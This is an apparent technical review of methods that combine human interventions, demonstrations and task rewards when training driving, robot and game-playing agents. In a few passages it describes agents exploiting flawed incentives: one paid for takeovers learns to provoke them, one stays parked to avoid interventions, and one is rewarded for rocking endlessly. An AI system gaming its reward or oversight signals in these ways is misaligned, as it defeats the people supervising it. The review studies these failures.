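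The five participants in the human study were college students in their twenties with a driving licence and some experience of video games. They practised until they had completed at least ten successful episodes, and the researchers randomised the order in which each person used the methods. The researchers told them to intervene in danger, when the car broke traffic rules, or whenever the agent drove in a way they wouldn't, so the interventions could reflect personal driving preferences as well as safety concerns.

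Participants gave PVP 4.8 out of 5 for both compliance and performance, while the next best method scored 4.0 and 3.7. PVP's lead was smaller on the stress scale, where a higher score means a more relaxed supervisor. It scored 4.7 and the next best method 4.5. HACO scored 2.3 on that scale, and the researchers attribute much of this to its jittery driving. HACO's policy chooses actions partly at random. Supervisors found random movements tiring to watch and hard to correct, so PVP's policy always chooses the same action in the same state.

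Learning only from interventions also has drawbacks. HACO's agents drove slowly and yielded too often at junctions. Li, Peng and Zhou explain that supervisors usually rescue a car by slowing it down, so the agent learns to slow down. The native reward, which gives points for progress and speed, seems like a natural way to correct such habits.

### What the reward changed

Peng and colleagues added the native reward to PVP in MetaDrive and CARLA, using the same reward formula in both. The figures after ± are standard deviations across repeated runs.

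| | MetaDrive, PVP | MetaDrive, with reward | CARLA, PVP | CARLA, with reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.857 ± 0.04 | 0.755 | 0.73 ± 0.08 | 0.467 |
| Route completion | not reported | not reported | 0.92 ± 0.05 | 0.793 |
| Average return | 354 ± 24 | 319 | not reported | not reported |
| Crashes per test episode | 0.898 ± 0.15 | 0.767 | not reported | not reported |
| Crashes during training | 77 ± 9 | 30 | not reported | not reported |
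| Human-controlled steps | 14,600 | 12,800 | 6,600 | 4,400 |

Adding the reward hurt performance less than most other changes to the method. In CARLA, removing the equal split, discarding the agent's own driving data or making the policy random each left the success rate at 0.33 or below. In MetaDrive, the agent with the reward did about as well as TD3, the reinforcement learning algorithm PVP is built on, trained with the reward alone. TD3 had a success rate of 0.70 and an average return of 318, but it needed a million steps, 25 times as many as the agent that also had interventions, so the interventions evidently still helped when the critic received both signals.

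Peng and colleagues conclude only that adding the reward brought no significant improvement. They suggest the reward "might not be aligned with human preference", but they don't test this explanation.

### Does reward conflict explain the drop?

The average return fell from 354 to 319, whereas reward conflict should have raised it. The success rate also fell, although arriving earns 10 points, as did route completion in CARLA, where every metre earns a point. Crashes, which people clearly dislike, fell slightly in the tests and by more than half during training. By these measures, the agent got worse mainly at things that earn points, which suggests an optimisation failure.

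This doesn't rule out reward conflict. The algorithm maximises the discounted return, which favours hurrying, but the reported figure appears to be the undiscounted total for each episode. A car that took a bend too fast and left the road would lower that total. Hurrying should also have caused more crashes, but Peng and colleagues don't report speeds or how often each car left the road, so readers can't check whether it did.

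People's opinions of the two agents would be the most direct evidence, but nobody rated the agent trained with the reward. The questionnaire covered only PVP and three other methods, all trained without it. The agent trained with the reward might have been more abrupt, or followed other cars too closely, without this affecting its success rate. If so, the conjecture would be right about some preferences but would not explain the drop in the table.

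Some of the drop may be due to chance. Peng and colleagues give standard deviations for experiments they repeated but none for the reward variants, so each variant probably ran once. The success rate with reward was about 2.5 standard deviations below PVP's average in MetaDrive and about 3.3 below it in CARLA. The difference in test crashes was less than one standard deviation, so it may be due to chance alone. But these standard deviations come from only a few runs, and results also vary with the supervisor. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025), which uses PVP as a baseline, replaces people with trained networks in some experiments, partly because results with real people vary so much between trials.

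HACO shows how large this variation can be. Its success rate with a steering wheel in MetaDrive was 0.83 in its original paper but 0.36 when Peng and colleagues ran it, although the two teams overlapped. PVP scored 0.81 with a steering wheel, 0.86 with a keyboard and 0.92 with a gamepad. The 0.755 with the reward is below all three PVP scores, but only 0.055 below the lowest.

The difference in the amount of human data makes the comparison harder still. With the reward, the person controlled 12 per cent fewer steps in MetaDrive and a third fewer in CARLA. Fewer interventions mean fewer labels, which could make the agent worse. But the person may also have intervened less because the reward was helping the agent during training. In MetaDrive, the amount of human data seems a weak explanation, because the gamepad agent had the best success rate with only 7,400 human-controlled steps, but there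 is no similar comparison for CARLA.

### Two signals on different scales

Another possible cause is that the labels and the reward imply values of very different sizes. The labels are +1 and −1, but a car in MetaDrive earns about 1 point at every step. The numbers below illustrate how this could go wrong and are not measurements from the paper.

Suppose the car earns 1 point per step for 350 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the return from the start is

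$$\frac{1-0.99^{350}}{1-0.99} \approx 97$$

Now suppose the supervisor takes over in a state with this value and steers left. The label gives that action a target of 1, while TD learning, which now includes the reward, gives it a target of about 97. If the two count equally and the TD target stays fixed, the critic minimises

$$(Q-1)^2 + (Q-97)^2$$

and the value settles halfway between the targets, at 49. The simulator never carried out the overruled action, so TD learning gives it no target and its value stays at −1.

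The agent can also choose actions that neither it nor the supervisor proposed, such as steering half as far to the left. These actions have no label in this state, so the critic has to estimate their values from similar states in which the agent drove freely, where values may be near 97.

| Action | Label | TD target | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human's action | +1 | 97 | 49 |
| Overruled action | −1 | none | −1 |
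| Unlabelled action | none | about 97 elsewhere | perhaps 97 |

The policy chooses the action with the highest value, so it avoids the overruled action but also passes over the one the person demonstrated. The +1 label was meant to recommend the human's action, but here it lowers that action's value by 48 points. This problem doesn't arise without the reward, because TD learning can then only pass on discounted labels, so +1 is about the highest value an action can have.

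Changing the weights doesn't help much. If the label counts twice as much as the TD target, the human's action settles at 33, which is still far below 97.

Letting the TD target move can make matters worse during a long takeover, because the value of each human action depends partly on the value of the next. If the last human-controlled step has a value of 49, the TD target for the step before it is 1 + 0.99 × 49, or about 49.5. Averaging this with the label gives 25. The step before that gets 13, and the values approach 2 further back. The first moments of a long, skilful rescue would then have almost no value compared with ordinary driving.

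Real training was probably less extreme. The critic's values start near zero, and 40,000 steps may not be enough for them to get near 97. A neural network also tends to give similar actions similar values, so lowering the value of the human's action would lower the values of similar actions too. Finally, the agent reached its destination three times out of four, which would be unlikely if it had rejected most of what its supervisor showed it.

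Peng and colleagues plot the critic's values for PVP and for the version trained on the gap alone, but they don't plot proxy values with the reward added. Their paper therefore doesn't show whether the scales of the reward and the labels clashed. It also doesn't mention rescaling the reward to match the labels.

An easy test would be to multiply the reward by 0.01, which would make the 350-step drive worth 0.97, close to the label for a good action. Rescaling wouldn't change which policy earns the most reward, so any conflict between the reward and human preference would remain. If success recovered anyway, the difference in scale would be the likelier cause of the drop. The rescaled rewards still wouldn't fully match the labels, because a car near the end of its route has little reward left to collect, while an intervention there would still be labeled +1. The test would also need several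 runs with similar amounts of human data.

Peng and colleagues added the reward from the start and didn't test a separate reward stage after learning from interventions, so their results don't show whether such a stage would make the policy worse.

### Leaving the reward out, or giving it its own critic

The group's next method stayed reward-free. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, kept PVP's labels and reward-free TD learning, and added a cloning loss to the policy. Their method, PVP4Real, trains the policy to minimise

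$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{s,\,a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a_h)\sim B_h}\big[\log\pi(a_h\mid s)\big]$$

In PVP, the person's action influences the policy only through the critic. The added term also pulls the policy directly towards that action. The term gives the critic no new target, so the critic's values can stay between −1 and +1.

Two robots, a four-legged one and a wheeled delivery robot, learned from scratch with PVP4Real. Each task took 2,000 steps, or about seven minutes of supervision, and finished within 15 minutes including delays. The baseline was behavioural cloning on a similar amount of human data, and each test had 20 trials. In a corridor, using only camera and depth images, the robot trained with PVP4Real reached the far end every time, while the clone did so in 25 per cent of trials. With a person walking about in the corridor, the success rates were 90 per cent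 for PVP4Real and 45 per cent for the clone. The four-legged robot also learned to follow a person. It kept up through every sharp turn, though training had included none, while the clone lost the person every time.

These results favor learning from interventions over cloning recorded demonstrations. They don't show whether a reward would have made the robots better or worse, since nobody had defined one for them.

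*Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* tries to use rewards and human corrections without putting them on one scale. It trains one critic on both, but replaces fixed labels with a margin loss, which pushes the value of the human's action above those of the alternatives. A margin of 1 works whether the other values are near 0 or near 96, so a large reward doesn't turn the person's correction into a penalty.

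Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration*, use a separate critic for each signal. They argue that adding the reward throughout training can destabilise learning because proxy values and rewards disagree, and that adding it after the agent has learned from people can greatly reduce performance because the reward may not match human preference. They give these arguments as reasons for their design, not as findings, and their main comparison in MetaDrive includes no agent trained in either way.

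The C-HAC method begins with a version of PVP in which the critic predicts a range of possible values instead of a single number. A second critic learns from the reward but doesn't influence the policy at first. The algorithm then keeps this policy unchanged and trains a copy of it on the reward critic's values. At each step, the car follows the copy only if the reward critic predicts with enough confidence that the copy's action will earn more reward than the original policy's action. Otherwise, it follows the original.

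The first stage took 50,000 steps, 15,000 of them under human control, and ended with a success rate of 0.83. After another 950,000 steps with the reward, the success rate was 0.91 and crashes per episode had fallen from 0.31 to 0.16. A reward-only agent using the same base algorithm reached 0.77 after a million steps, with 0.47 crashes per episode. These figures are averages over three runs for C-HAC and five for the reward-only agent.

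The reward in these experiments had the same terms as the one Peng and colleagues added to PVP, including the same amounts for arrival, collisions and leaving the road. It is therefore unlikely to conflict strongly with arriving safely, since a car trained on it arrived more often and crashed less. It could still conflict with preferences about comfort or style, which the success and crash rates don't measure.

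C-HAC also doesn't isolate the benefit of separate critics. Its agent trained for 25 times as many steps as the PVP agent with the reward, started its second stage with a trained reward critic, and could always fall back on the policy it had learned from people. Li, Wang and colleagues reran PVP for comparison and got a success rate of 0.81, which would cut the MetaDrive gap from ten percentage points to about five.

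## When do demonstrations, corrections and reward work well together?

Several systems that use both human signals and a reward have done better than systems that use only one, and some of them combine the two from the first step. These systems differ in whether the human signal affects the agent's choice of action, the critic's training, the stored experience or the reward itself.

### Keeping human feedback out of the critic

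In TAMER, a training method for simple agents, a person watches the agent and presses one button to approve and another to disapprove. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, call this evaluative feedback and distinguish it from corrective feedback, such as an intervention. TAMER fits a model $\hat H(s,a)$ that predicts the person's feedback, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted feedback.

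People judge an action with its later consequences in mind, so their feedback resembles a Q-value more than a reward. It is informative about every action, but people make mistakes, get bored and often have low standards. TAMER agents therefore learn quickly but may level off below agents trained on the task's reward. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, tried eight ways of using a finished feedback model to help an agent learn from reward. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, then tested the four most successful ones more thoroughly:

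| Technique | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Adds $\beta \hat H$ to the reward |
| Q augmentation | Adds $\beta \hat H$ to the Q-value, both for choosing actions and for updating the critic |
| Action biasing | Adds $\beta \hat H$ to the Q-value only for choosing actions |
| Control sharing | Takes the action that $\hat H$ rates highest with probability $\beta$ |

The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the human influence. It shrinks after every episode in all the techniques except Q augmentation.

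One task was mountain car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill and loses 1 point per step until it reaches the top. The other was cart pole, in which a moving cart earns 1 point for each step it keeps a pole upright. To succeed fully, a technique had to beat both feedback alone and reward alone, over the whole run and at its end. Action biasing and control sharing did so in both tasks, and Q augmentation only in cart pole. Reward shaping made no significant difference in cart pole, even with the best $\beta$. Knox and Stone concluded that the techniques worked better the more directly they affected action choice, and worse the more they affected the critic's updates.

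Mountain car illustrates why. Suppose the trainer approves of each swing that builds up speed, and $\hat H$ predicts feedback of 1.5 for every step of those swings. With $\beta = 1$, reward shaping turns the loss of 1 point per step into a gain of 0.5. If $\beta$ stayed at 1 and the discount factor were 0.99, rocking back and forth forever would be worth 50 points, and reaching the top would only stop the gains. Action biasing also makes the agent more likely to swing, but the critic still learns that each step loses a point. As $\beta$ shrinks, the agent's choices depend more on the critic's values, which the trainer's approval hasn't distorted.

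One of the original eight techniques avoids this loop by rewarding only changes in the trainer's predicted approval, so that gains and losses cancel when the agent returns to where it started. It wasn't among the four that worked well, so removing a bad incentive isn't enough to make feedback useful. Another technique that wasn't among the four first trained the critic to output a multiple of $\hat H$, then continued training on reward.

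In the 2012 paper, the trainer could also give feedback while the agent was learning from reward. The influence of $\hat H$ rose in situations where the trainer had recently given feedback and slowly faded elsewhere. Action biasing and control sharing worked in this setting too.

These were small tasks with simple critics, and one of the researchers trained the only feedback model for cart pole. In the experiments, the reward alone also defined good behaviour, and the trainer served as a guide to it. If a trainer preferred a gentle style of driving that the reward ignored, that preference would lose its influence as $\beta$ shrank.

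### A margin instead of a label

Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, trained one critic on both signals and still made large gains. Their method, DQfD, first trains on recordings of a person playing an Atari game. The agent then plays the game itself and learns from the score, but keeps the recordings in its training data permanently. In addition to TD learning, DQfD applies a margin loss to each action $a_E$ that the human took:

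$$J_E = \max_a\big[Q(s,a) + l(a_E,a)\big] - Q(s,a_E)$$

Here $l$ is 0 for the human's action and 0.8 for any other. The loss is zero when the human's action is valued at least 0.8 higher than every alternative. Unlike PVP's fixed labels, this loss lets TD learning set the overall level of the values.

The two losses also differ in strength. A squared loss towards a fixed label pulls harder the further a value is from the label, while the margin loss pulls with constant strength. Suppose a human driver braked late, which is worth 10 points, and the agent has discovered that braking early is worth 13. With one TD loss, fixed targets and equal weights, which simplifies the real method, the critic minimises

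$$(Q_{\text{late}}-10)^2 + (Q_{\text{early}}-13)^2 + \max(0,\; Q_{\text{early}}+0.8-Q_{\text{late}})$$

The values settle at 10.5 for late braking and 12.5 for early braking, so the agent brakes early. If early braking were worth only 10.4, the values would be 10.5 and 9.9, and the agent would copy the driver. In this calculation, the agent departs from the demonstration when the alternative is worth over 1 point more. An action the agent has never tried has no TD target, so the critic can keep its value 0.8 below that of the human's action. The agent therefore copies the person unless it has evidence that another action earns clearly more reward.

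Hester and colleagues also compressed the scores. Earlier agents treated every reward above 1 as 1, so they had no reason to prefer 25,000 points to 10 in the detective game Private Eye. DQfD replaces a positive reward $r$ with $\log(1+r)$, which turns 25,000 into about 10.1 and 10 into about 2.4. The larger reward is still worth more, but not so much more that the margin stops mattering. However, this changes the objective. Ignoring discounting, five rewards of 10 now count for more than one of 25,000.

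The researchers tested DQfD on 42 games, with 3 to 12 human demonstrations of each. During the first million steps, DQfD outscored a similar agent without demonstrations in 41 of the games, and that agent took 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD beat pure imitation in 39 games and the best human demonstration in 14.

The advantage was smaller in the long run. Judged by each agent's best stretch of play, the agent without demonstrations outscored DQfD in 22 of the 42 games. Many of these differences were small, but in Video Pinball the agent without demonstrations scored about 101,000 and DQfD about 19,000. Demonstrations helped most in games where an agent rarely finds points by itself. In Private Eye, the agent without demonstrations scored 154, DQfD 42,457 and pure imitation 43,048.

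Ibarz and colleagues also trained their agents with DQfD, and their learned reward damaged play in Private Eye. In the study that used the game's own score, DQfD lost almost nothing relative to imitation. The studies differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that the margin loss can't make up for a faulty reward.

### Sharing only the data

A simpler approach is to store human actions alongside the agent's own and train on all of them in the same way. Hester and colleagues tested two versions of this on Montezuma's Revenge and Q-Bert. Both did worse than DQfD and a method that replaced the margin loss with a cloning-type loss. They warned that rewards and demonstrations are very different training signals and that "naive approaches to combining them can have disastrous results".

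RLPD, which Ball and colleagues introduced in 2023, has made sharing data more practical. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes it as soft actor-critic with more updates per step, layer normalisation and several critics. Zhou and colleagues used the same additions to limit critic errors.

HIL-SERL, published in *Science Robotics* in 2025, adds live human interventions to the stored data of a robot learning by reinforcement. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) adopts this set-up for its own robots. In its tasks the robot earns 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and in one task a trained classifier decides whether the robot has succeeded. With a discount factor of 0.99, a correction that leads to success 50 steps later is worth about 0.61, and one that never leads to success is worth 0. The person's action gets no label, so a clumsy correction doesn't get a high value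 just because a person made it. All the values come from one reward, so they are on the same scale.

Teegavarapu and colleagues had eight people supervise HIL-SERL training on three simulated manipulation tasks. The 24 runs averaged roughly 8,000 steps each, and the final policies succeeded in about 70 to 80 per cent of attempts. The researchers had made these tasks easier by fixing the robot's starting position and the goal. In a later comparison with varied starting positions, HIL-SERL failed to learn one task within 8,000 steps and another within 12,000. A likely reason is that, with a reward only for success, the critic can't rate useful corrections above useless ones until some attempts succeed.

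### Using interventions as the reward

RLIF uses RLPD to train the agent on a reward of −1 for the step just before an intervention and 0 for every other step, with no task reward. Luo and colleagues argue that people find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. For example, a safety driver might prevent a collision by slamming on the brakes. An agent that copied the driver would learn to brake hard at the last moment, but an agent trained to avoid interventions can learn to avoid getting that close to a collision.

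This is the opposite of paying for takeovers, which taught Peng and colleagues' agent to provoke them. It carries the opposite risk, since an agent might avoid interventions by doing nothing, as one version of HACO did when it stayed parked. RLIF therefore depends on supervisors who also step in when the agent is idle. The simulated supervisors in its main experiments do this because they compare the agent's action $a$ with their own action $a_h$:

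$$P(\text{intervene}) = \begin{cases} 0.95 & \text{if } Q_{\text{ref}}(s,a_h) > Q_{\text{ref}}(s,a)+\delta \\ 0.05 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The critic $Q_{\text{ref}}$ represents the supervisor's judgement, and $\delta$ is how much worse the agent's action has to be. Because this judgement is separate from the supervisor's own policy, a supervisor can act badly but still recognise good behaviour.

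The table compares RLIF with HG-DAgger, which copies the supervisor's corrections. Results for the pen task are success rates in per cent. In the other tasks, a score of 100 means the agent matches a reference expert's performance.

| Task | Supervisor's level | HG-DAgger | RLIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen | 90 | 73 | 88 |
| Turning a pen | 10 | 29 | 64 |
| Walking | 110 | 54 | 109 |
| Walking | 20 | 12 | 103 |
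| Hopping | 110 | 80 | 109 |
| Hopping | 15 | 25 | 108 |

RLIF agents walked and hopped well even when the simulated supervisor could barely do so, but an excellent critic decided when these supervisors intervened. With the weakest walking supervisor, the score fell from 103 to 67 when a mediocre critic made that decision, and to 34 with a poor one. The critic estimates returns in the task, so the interventions gave the agent information about the task's reward. RLIF therefore removes the need to write a reward, but still requires someone who knows what good behaviour is.

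Luo and colleagues prove a bound with the same message. If $V^*$ is the best possible return, $V_{\text{ref}}$ the return of the policy behind the supervisor's judgement, and $V_h$ the return of the supervisor's own actions, then

$$V^* - V_{\text{RLIF}} \le \min\big(V^*-V_{\text{ref}},\; V^*-V_h\big) + \frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\epsilon$ measures how often the agent's actions differ from theirs. For imitation, the corresponding bound contains only $V^*-V_h$, so a poor demonstrator makes the guarantee weaker. The proof assumes that neither of the supervisor's two policies would itself trigger an intervention. A tolerant supervisor also weakens the guarantee, because a discount factor of 0.99 multiplies $\delta\epsilon$ by 100.

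Real people supervised RLIF in two robot tasks, each starting from five imperfect demonstrations. In 20 minutes, the robot learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, and it succeeded in all 20 test trials. It unfolded a cloth in 95 per cent of trials. The cloth task suits this method because it is hard to write a formula for an unfolded cloth, but a person can easily see when the robot is going wrong.

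### When people actually intervene

RLIF's simulated supervisors react to a single bad action. Teegavarapu and colleagues checked their recordings of eight people and found that real supervisors instead took over when the robot's progress had stalled or reversed over several steps. The agent's actions just before takeovers were about as good as at other times.

The corrections were also poor. After a typical intervention action, reaching the goal would take about 3.2 times as long as after the best action, compared with 1.9 times for actions in recorded demonstrations. In 30 per cent of interventions, the person left the robot further from the goal.

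A model based on stalled progress predicted interventions better than one based on bad actions, but neither was accurate. The stalled-progress model predicted 61 per cent of real interventions, and only about one in six of its predictions was correct. People clearly take other things into account, or vary. If they do react to stalls, RLIF may penalize an action that was no worse than the ones before it, and TD learning then has to carry the penalty back to earlier actions.

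Q-OIL, the method these researchers developed, keeps the task's reward and adds a small bonus $b$ for each human-controlled step. A single critic would pass this bonus back to the mistakes that caused the takeover. With a bonus of 0.025 and a discount factor of 0.99, a person controlling a 200-step attempt throughout would generate bonuses worth

$$0.025 \times \frac{1-0.99^{200}}{1-0.99} \approx 2.2$$

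which is more than twice the reward for success. An agent could then value being rescued more than completing the task.

Q-OIL prevents this by using two critics. One learns only from the task's reward. The other, which guides the policy, includes the bonus but takes its estimate for the next step from the first:

$$\text{target for } Q_{\text{opt}} = r + b + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

On steps without human control, $b$ is 0, so the bonus makes the person's action look better without raising the value of the mistake before it. As interventions become rare, they make up a smaller share of the training data, and the two critics converge. The policy is also trained with a cloning loss that has a small weight.

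As the bonus grew from 0.01 to 0.5, success in simulation stayed stable with two critics but fell with a single critic. This tests mixing signals more directly than the experiment with PVP and reward, because the researchers varied the size of the human signal while keeping the task the same.

On three tasks with a real robot arm, Q-OIL's success rates were 10 to 50 per cent higher than those of other methods, and it needed almost 30 per cent less human effort. The researchers also used Q-OIL to improve large pre-trained policies for two-armed robots, and compared it with a version that had the cloning loss but no bonus. Q-OIL put a bottle into the side pocket of a bag in 50 per cent of 30 trials, while the version without the bonus never succeeded. Q-OIL also did better at pouring coffee beans, succeeding in 70 per cent of trials against 30 per cent, but each version had only ten trials,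 so chance could explain that difference.

RLIF, like HIL-SERL, failed to learn within the budget when four people supervised simulated tasks. RLIF succeeded with the peg, but the tasks, starting positions and supervisors were different, so the two results don't contradict each other. The failure suggests that how well a method works can depend heavily on when people choose to intervene.

### Conditions for success

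The table sets these methods beside Peng and colleagues' attempt to add a reward to PVP.

| Method | How the human signal enters | What the reward covers |
|---|---|---|
| Action biasing, control sharing | Influences action choice, then fades | The whole task |
| DQfD | Keeps human actions a margin above others | The game's score |
| RLPD, HIL-SERL | Adds human actions to the data | Usually success or failure |
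| RLIF | Turns interventions into penalties | Whatever makes people intervene |
| Q-OIL | Adds a bonus in a separate critic | Success or failure |
| PVP with reward | Gives actions fixed values of +1 and −1 | Progress, speed, arrival and accidents |

In most of the successful cases, the reward described everything the researchers wanted, such as keeping a pole upright or putting a peg in its hole. Reward conflict and reward silence are unlikely in such tasks, so human data only has to help the agent reach a goal that the reward already specifies. A driving reward that omits comfort and following distance is a harder case, because human corrections may be the only source of information about them. RLIF could in principle handle this, since people can intervene over anything they dislike, but its experiments didn't test preferences about style.

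The successful methods also stop human signals from setting values on a scale that conflicts with the reward. But they differ from PVP in many other ways, including the tasks and the base algorithms, so their success doesn't prove that conflicting scales caused PVP's drop.

These studies mostly measure success, score or return, so a departure from human behaviour would count as an improvement if it raised those numbers. In the Atari game Road Runner, agents typically find a way to collect points that looks very different from human play. DQfD scored about 50,200 in that game, compared with 20,200 for its best human demonstration, and Hester and colleagues count this among its successes. Teegavarapu and colleagues similarly found that their supervisors and the final policies often solved a task in different ways, for example by grasping an object from opposite sides. Either side will do if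 a robot only has to move the object, but the same kind of change could be a loss in an agent that people want to play or drive like a person, and a success rate wouldn't reveal it.

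## Does human-like play and driving survive training on a reward?

An agent can score higher while playing or driving less like a person, and only studies that measure both score and resemblance to people can show this. Researchers usually measure resemblance by comparing either individual actions or whole paths.

### Looking for better moves in chess and Go

Chess is a simple first case because the people and the program have the same goal, winning. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) took networks that imitate online chess players and added a search program that looks ahead for winning moves. Each network had learned from about 10 million games between players of similar strength. The search favours moves to which the network gives a high probability, and the researchers varied the strength of this preference. They did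 the same in Go with a network that imitates professional players.

The clone's weights never change in this experiment, so forgetting and a badly trained critic can't explain the results. The table gives the percentage of human moves that each version predicted.

| Pull towards the clone | Chess, players rated 1100 | Chess, players rated 1900 | Go professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone alone | 51.1 | 53.2 | 57.8 |
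| 10 | 51.2 | 53.6 | 58.1 |
| 5 | 51.3 | 54.0 | 58.3 |
| 2 | 50.8 | 54.3 | 58.5 |
| 1 | 49.5 | 53.8 | 58.1 |
| 0.5 | 47.4 | 52.4 | 57.1 |

A little search makes the program both stronger and more human-like. With some settings, it won over 90 per cent of its games against the clone and also predicted more human moves than the clone did. Jacob and colleagues suggest that strong players plan deeply, so a model that plans resembles them better than one that doesn't. When the pull towards the clone is weak, the program plays less like humans, and its resemblance to weaker players falls soonest.

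Although training on the reward makes the program play less like a player rated 1100, the reward doesn't conflict with that player's goals, since the player would be glad to find the better move. The loss of resemblance would still be a fault in a program meant to give beginners a realistic opponent.

### Strong among copies, weak among people

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. Only one player can win outright, but that player almost always needs help from others, who can order their own units to support that player's. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they can signal their intentions only through their moves.

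Developers often train game-playing agents by self-play, in which the agent plays with copies of itself. This works well in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. In these games, sound self-play algorithms converge on a strategy that doesn't lose on average against anyone, provided the game is balanced. This guarantee doesn't hold when players have to cooperate, because many conventions may work equally well and people use only a few of them.

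Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road. Each earns 1 point if both keep left or both keep right, and loses 1 point if they choose differently. Copies of an agent that keeps left earn 1 point every time. If 95 per cent of people keep right, the same agent averages

$$0.05 \times 1 - 0.95 \times 1 = -0.9$$

when it meets people. The reward is identical in both cases. Among copies, keeping left earns as much as keeping right, so a comparison of returns would indicate reward silence. Among people, keeping left earns far less, so the same habit counts as an optimisation failure, caused by training with the wrong partners.

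A clone starts with human conventions but can still lose them when it is trained on a reward. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a network on more than 150,000 human games and then continued training it by self-play. The versions from before and after self-play both beat the popular rule-based programs, but Jacob and colleagues describe the effect of self-play as a "breakdown in cooperation". *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the reward-trained version did better among other self-play agents but worse among clones of people.

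Betrayal is a possible explanation. A copy of the agent that accepts support without returning it may gain at first, so all the copies learn to do this. Offering support then no longer helps, and the agent stops doing it. This is the right response to its copies, but the agent misses out on gains from people who would have returned the support.

Self-play scores can also hide the problem. In these studies, a player's score is the square of its number of supply centres, divided by the sum of the squares for all seven players. The seven scores add up to 1, so copies of any agent playing each other average one seventh, or 14.3 per cent, however well or badly they play.

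### Keeping human conventions in Diplomacy

Jacob and colleagues used both measures in Diplomacy. For resemblance, they checked how often each agent's preferred order for a unit matched the human's in 226 games held out of training. An agent trained by self-play from scratch matched 29.1 per cent of the time. A self-play agent that started from a clone matched 37.8 per cent of the time, which they also considered poor.

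The researchers then added a KL penalty towards the clone to the search that chooses the agent's orders. With a fairly strong penalty, the agent predicted human orders about as well as the clone and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of it. With a penalty a hundredth as strong, the agent resembled people less but scored higher. Search without a penalty did worse than even this version, by about 5 per cent in score and 6 per cent in accuracy at predicting human orders, although it still considered only orders that the clone found likely.

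Bakhtin and colleagues built this kind of search into self-play training. Their agents, called Diplodocus, learn in games where every player balances its score against staying close to the clone, and some players stay closer than others. The researchers compared them with three other agents. DORA learned by self-play from scratch, DNVI by self-play starting from a clone, and BRBot learned to maximize its score against six fixed clones.

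| Agent | Score in a mixed pool of programs (%) | Score among people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | 29 | 26 |
| Diplodocus-High | 28 | 27 |
| BRBot | 18 | 23 |
| DNVI | 15 | not tested |
| DORA | 13 | 13 |

"High" and "Low" refer to the weakest penalty used in training, which was a hundred times stronger for Diplodocus-High than for Diplodocus-Low. The figures for people come from a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. Among the 43 participants with at least five games, Diplodocus-High ranked first and DORA 32nd. DORA's method had produced superhuman play in a two-player version of Diplomacy, so a lack of tactical skill probably didn't cause its weak result.

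The tournament scores have standard errors of 3 or 4 percentage points, which are small enough to distinguish Diplodocus from DORA, but not from BRBot or the best humans. The contractor running the tournament also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.

DNVI is the most relevant agent here because it began as a clone of human play. Its predictions of human orders got worse as training went on, and it ended far behind Diplodocus-High in both accuracy and score against human-like opponents. A reward for winning is consistent with what human players want, so the problem was the training, which gave DNVI no reason to keep conventions that the copies of itself it trained against had dropped. DNVI never played in the tournament, so its effect on real people is an inference from its results against programs.

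### What the Minecraft agent kept

*Video PreTraining (VPT)* offers a rougher comparison, based on what the agent obtained rather than how it played. The table compares the best agent trained to make a diamond pickaxe with proficient human players who had the same goal and ten-minute limit.

| Item | Agent, % of games | People, % of games |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | over 80 | 57 |
| Diamond | almost 20 | 15 |
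| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5 | 12 |

This agent was trained with a KL penalty for moving away from the cloned policy. Without the penalty, training stalled at the early items. This was an optimisation failure, since the later items would have earned more points.

Reward training made the agent more like people in some respects. The original clone made an average of 0.19 crafting tables an hour, compared with 5.44 for proficient players. After further imitation of early-game videos, it made 2.5 times as many, still far fewer than the players did. It could reliably make an iron pickaxe only after reward training.

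The clone also picked flowers, made dyes and explored villages, none of which was a step towards the pickaxe. The reward didn't directly encourage or penalise picking flowers or making dyes, but these habits took time that the agent could spend mining. Training could therefore have removed them either because the reward didn't cover them or because they left less time for mining, and we can't tell which from the item counts.

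### A reward for safe driving

Lu and colleagues trained driving agents with a cloning loss and a reward that covers only collisions and leaving the road. They used more than 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second scenes. A separate model rated each scene by how likely a planning program was to crash or nearly crash in it. The table shows results for agents trained on the most difficult tenth of the scenes. MGAIL is an imitation method that trains the agent in the states its own driving produces.

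| Method | Failures in the hardest 1% of scenes (%) | Failures in all scenes (%) | Distance covered, as % of the human's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.79 | 3.64 | 98 |
| MGAIL | 4.21 | 2.45 | 97 |
| Reward alone | 4.33 | 5.60 | 71 |
| Reward and cloning | 2.59 | 2.81 | 88 |

In the hardest scenes, combining imitation with the reward reduced failures (collisions or driving off the road) by 38 per cent compared with MGAIL. Across all scenes, MGAIL failed slightly less often, but the difference was within the variation between runs. The reward therefore helped mainly where human recordings were scarce.

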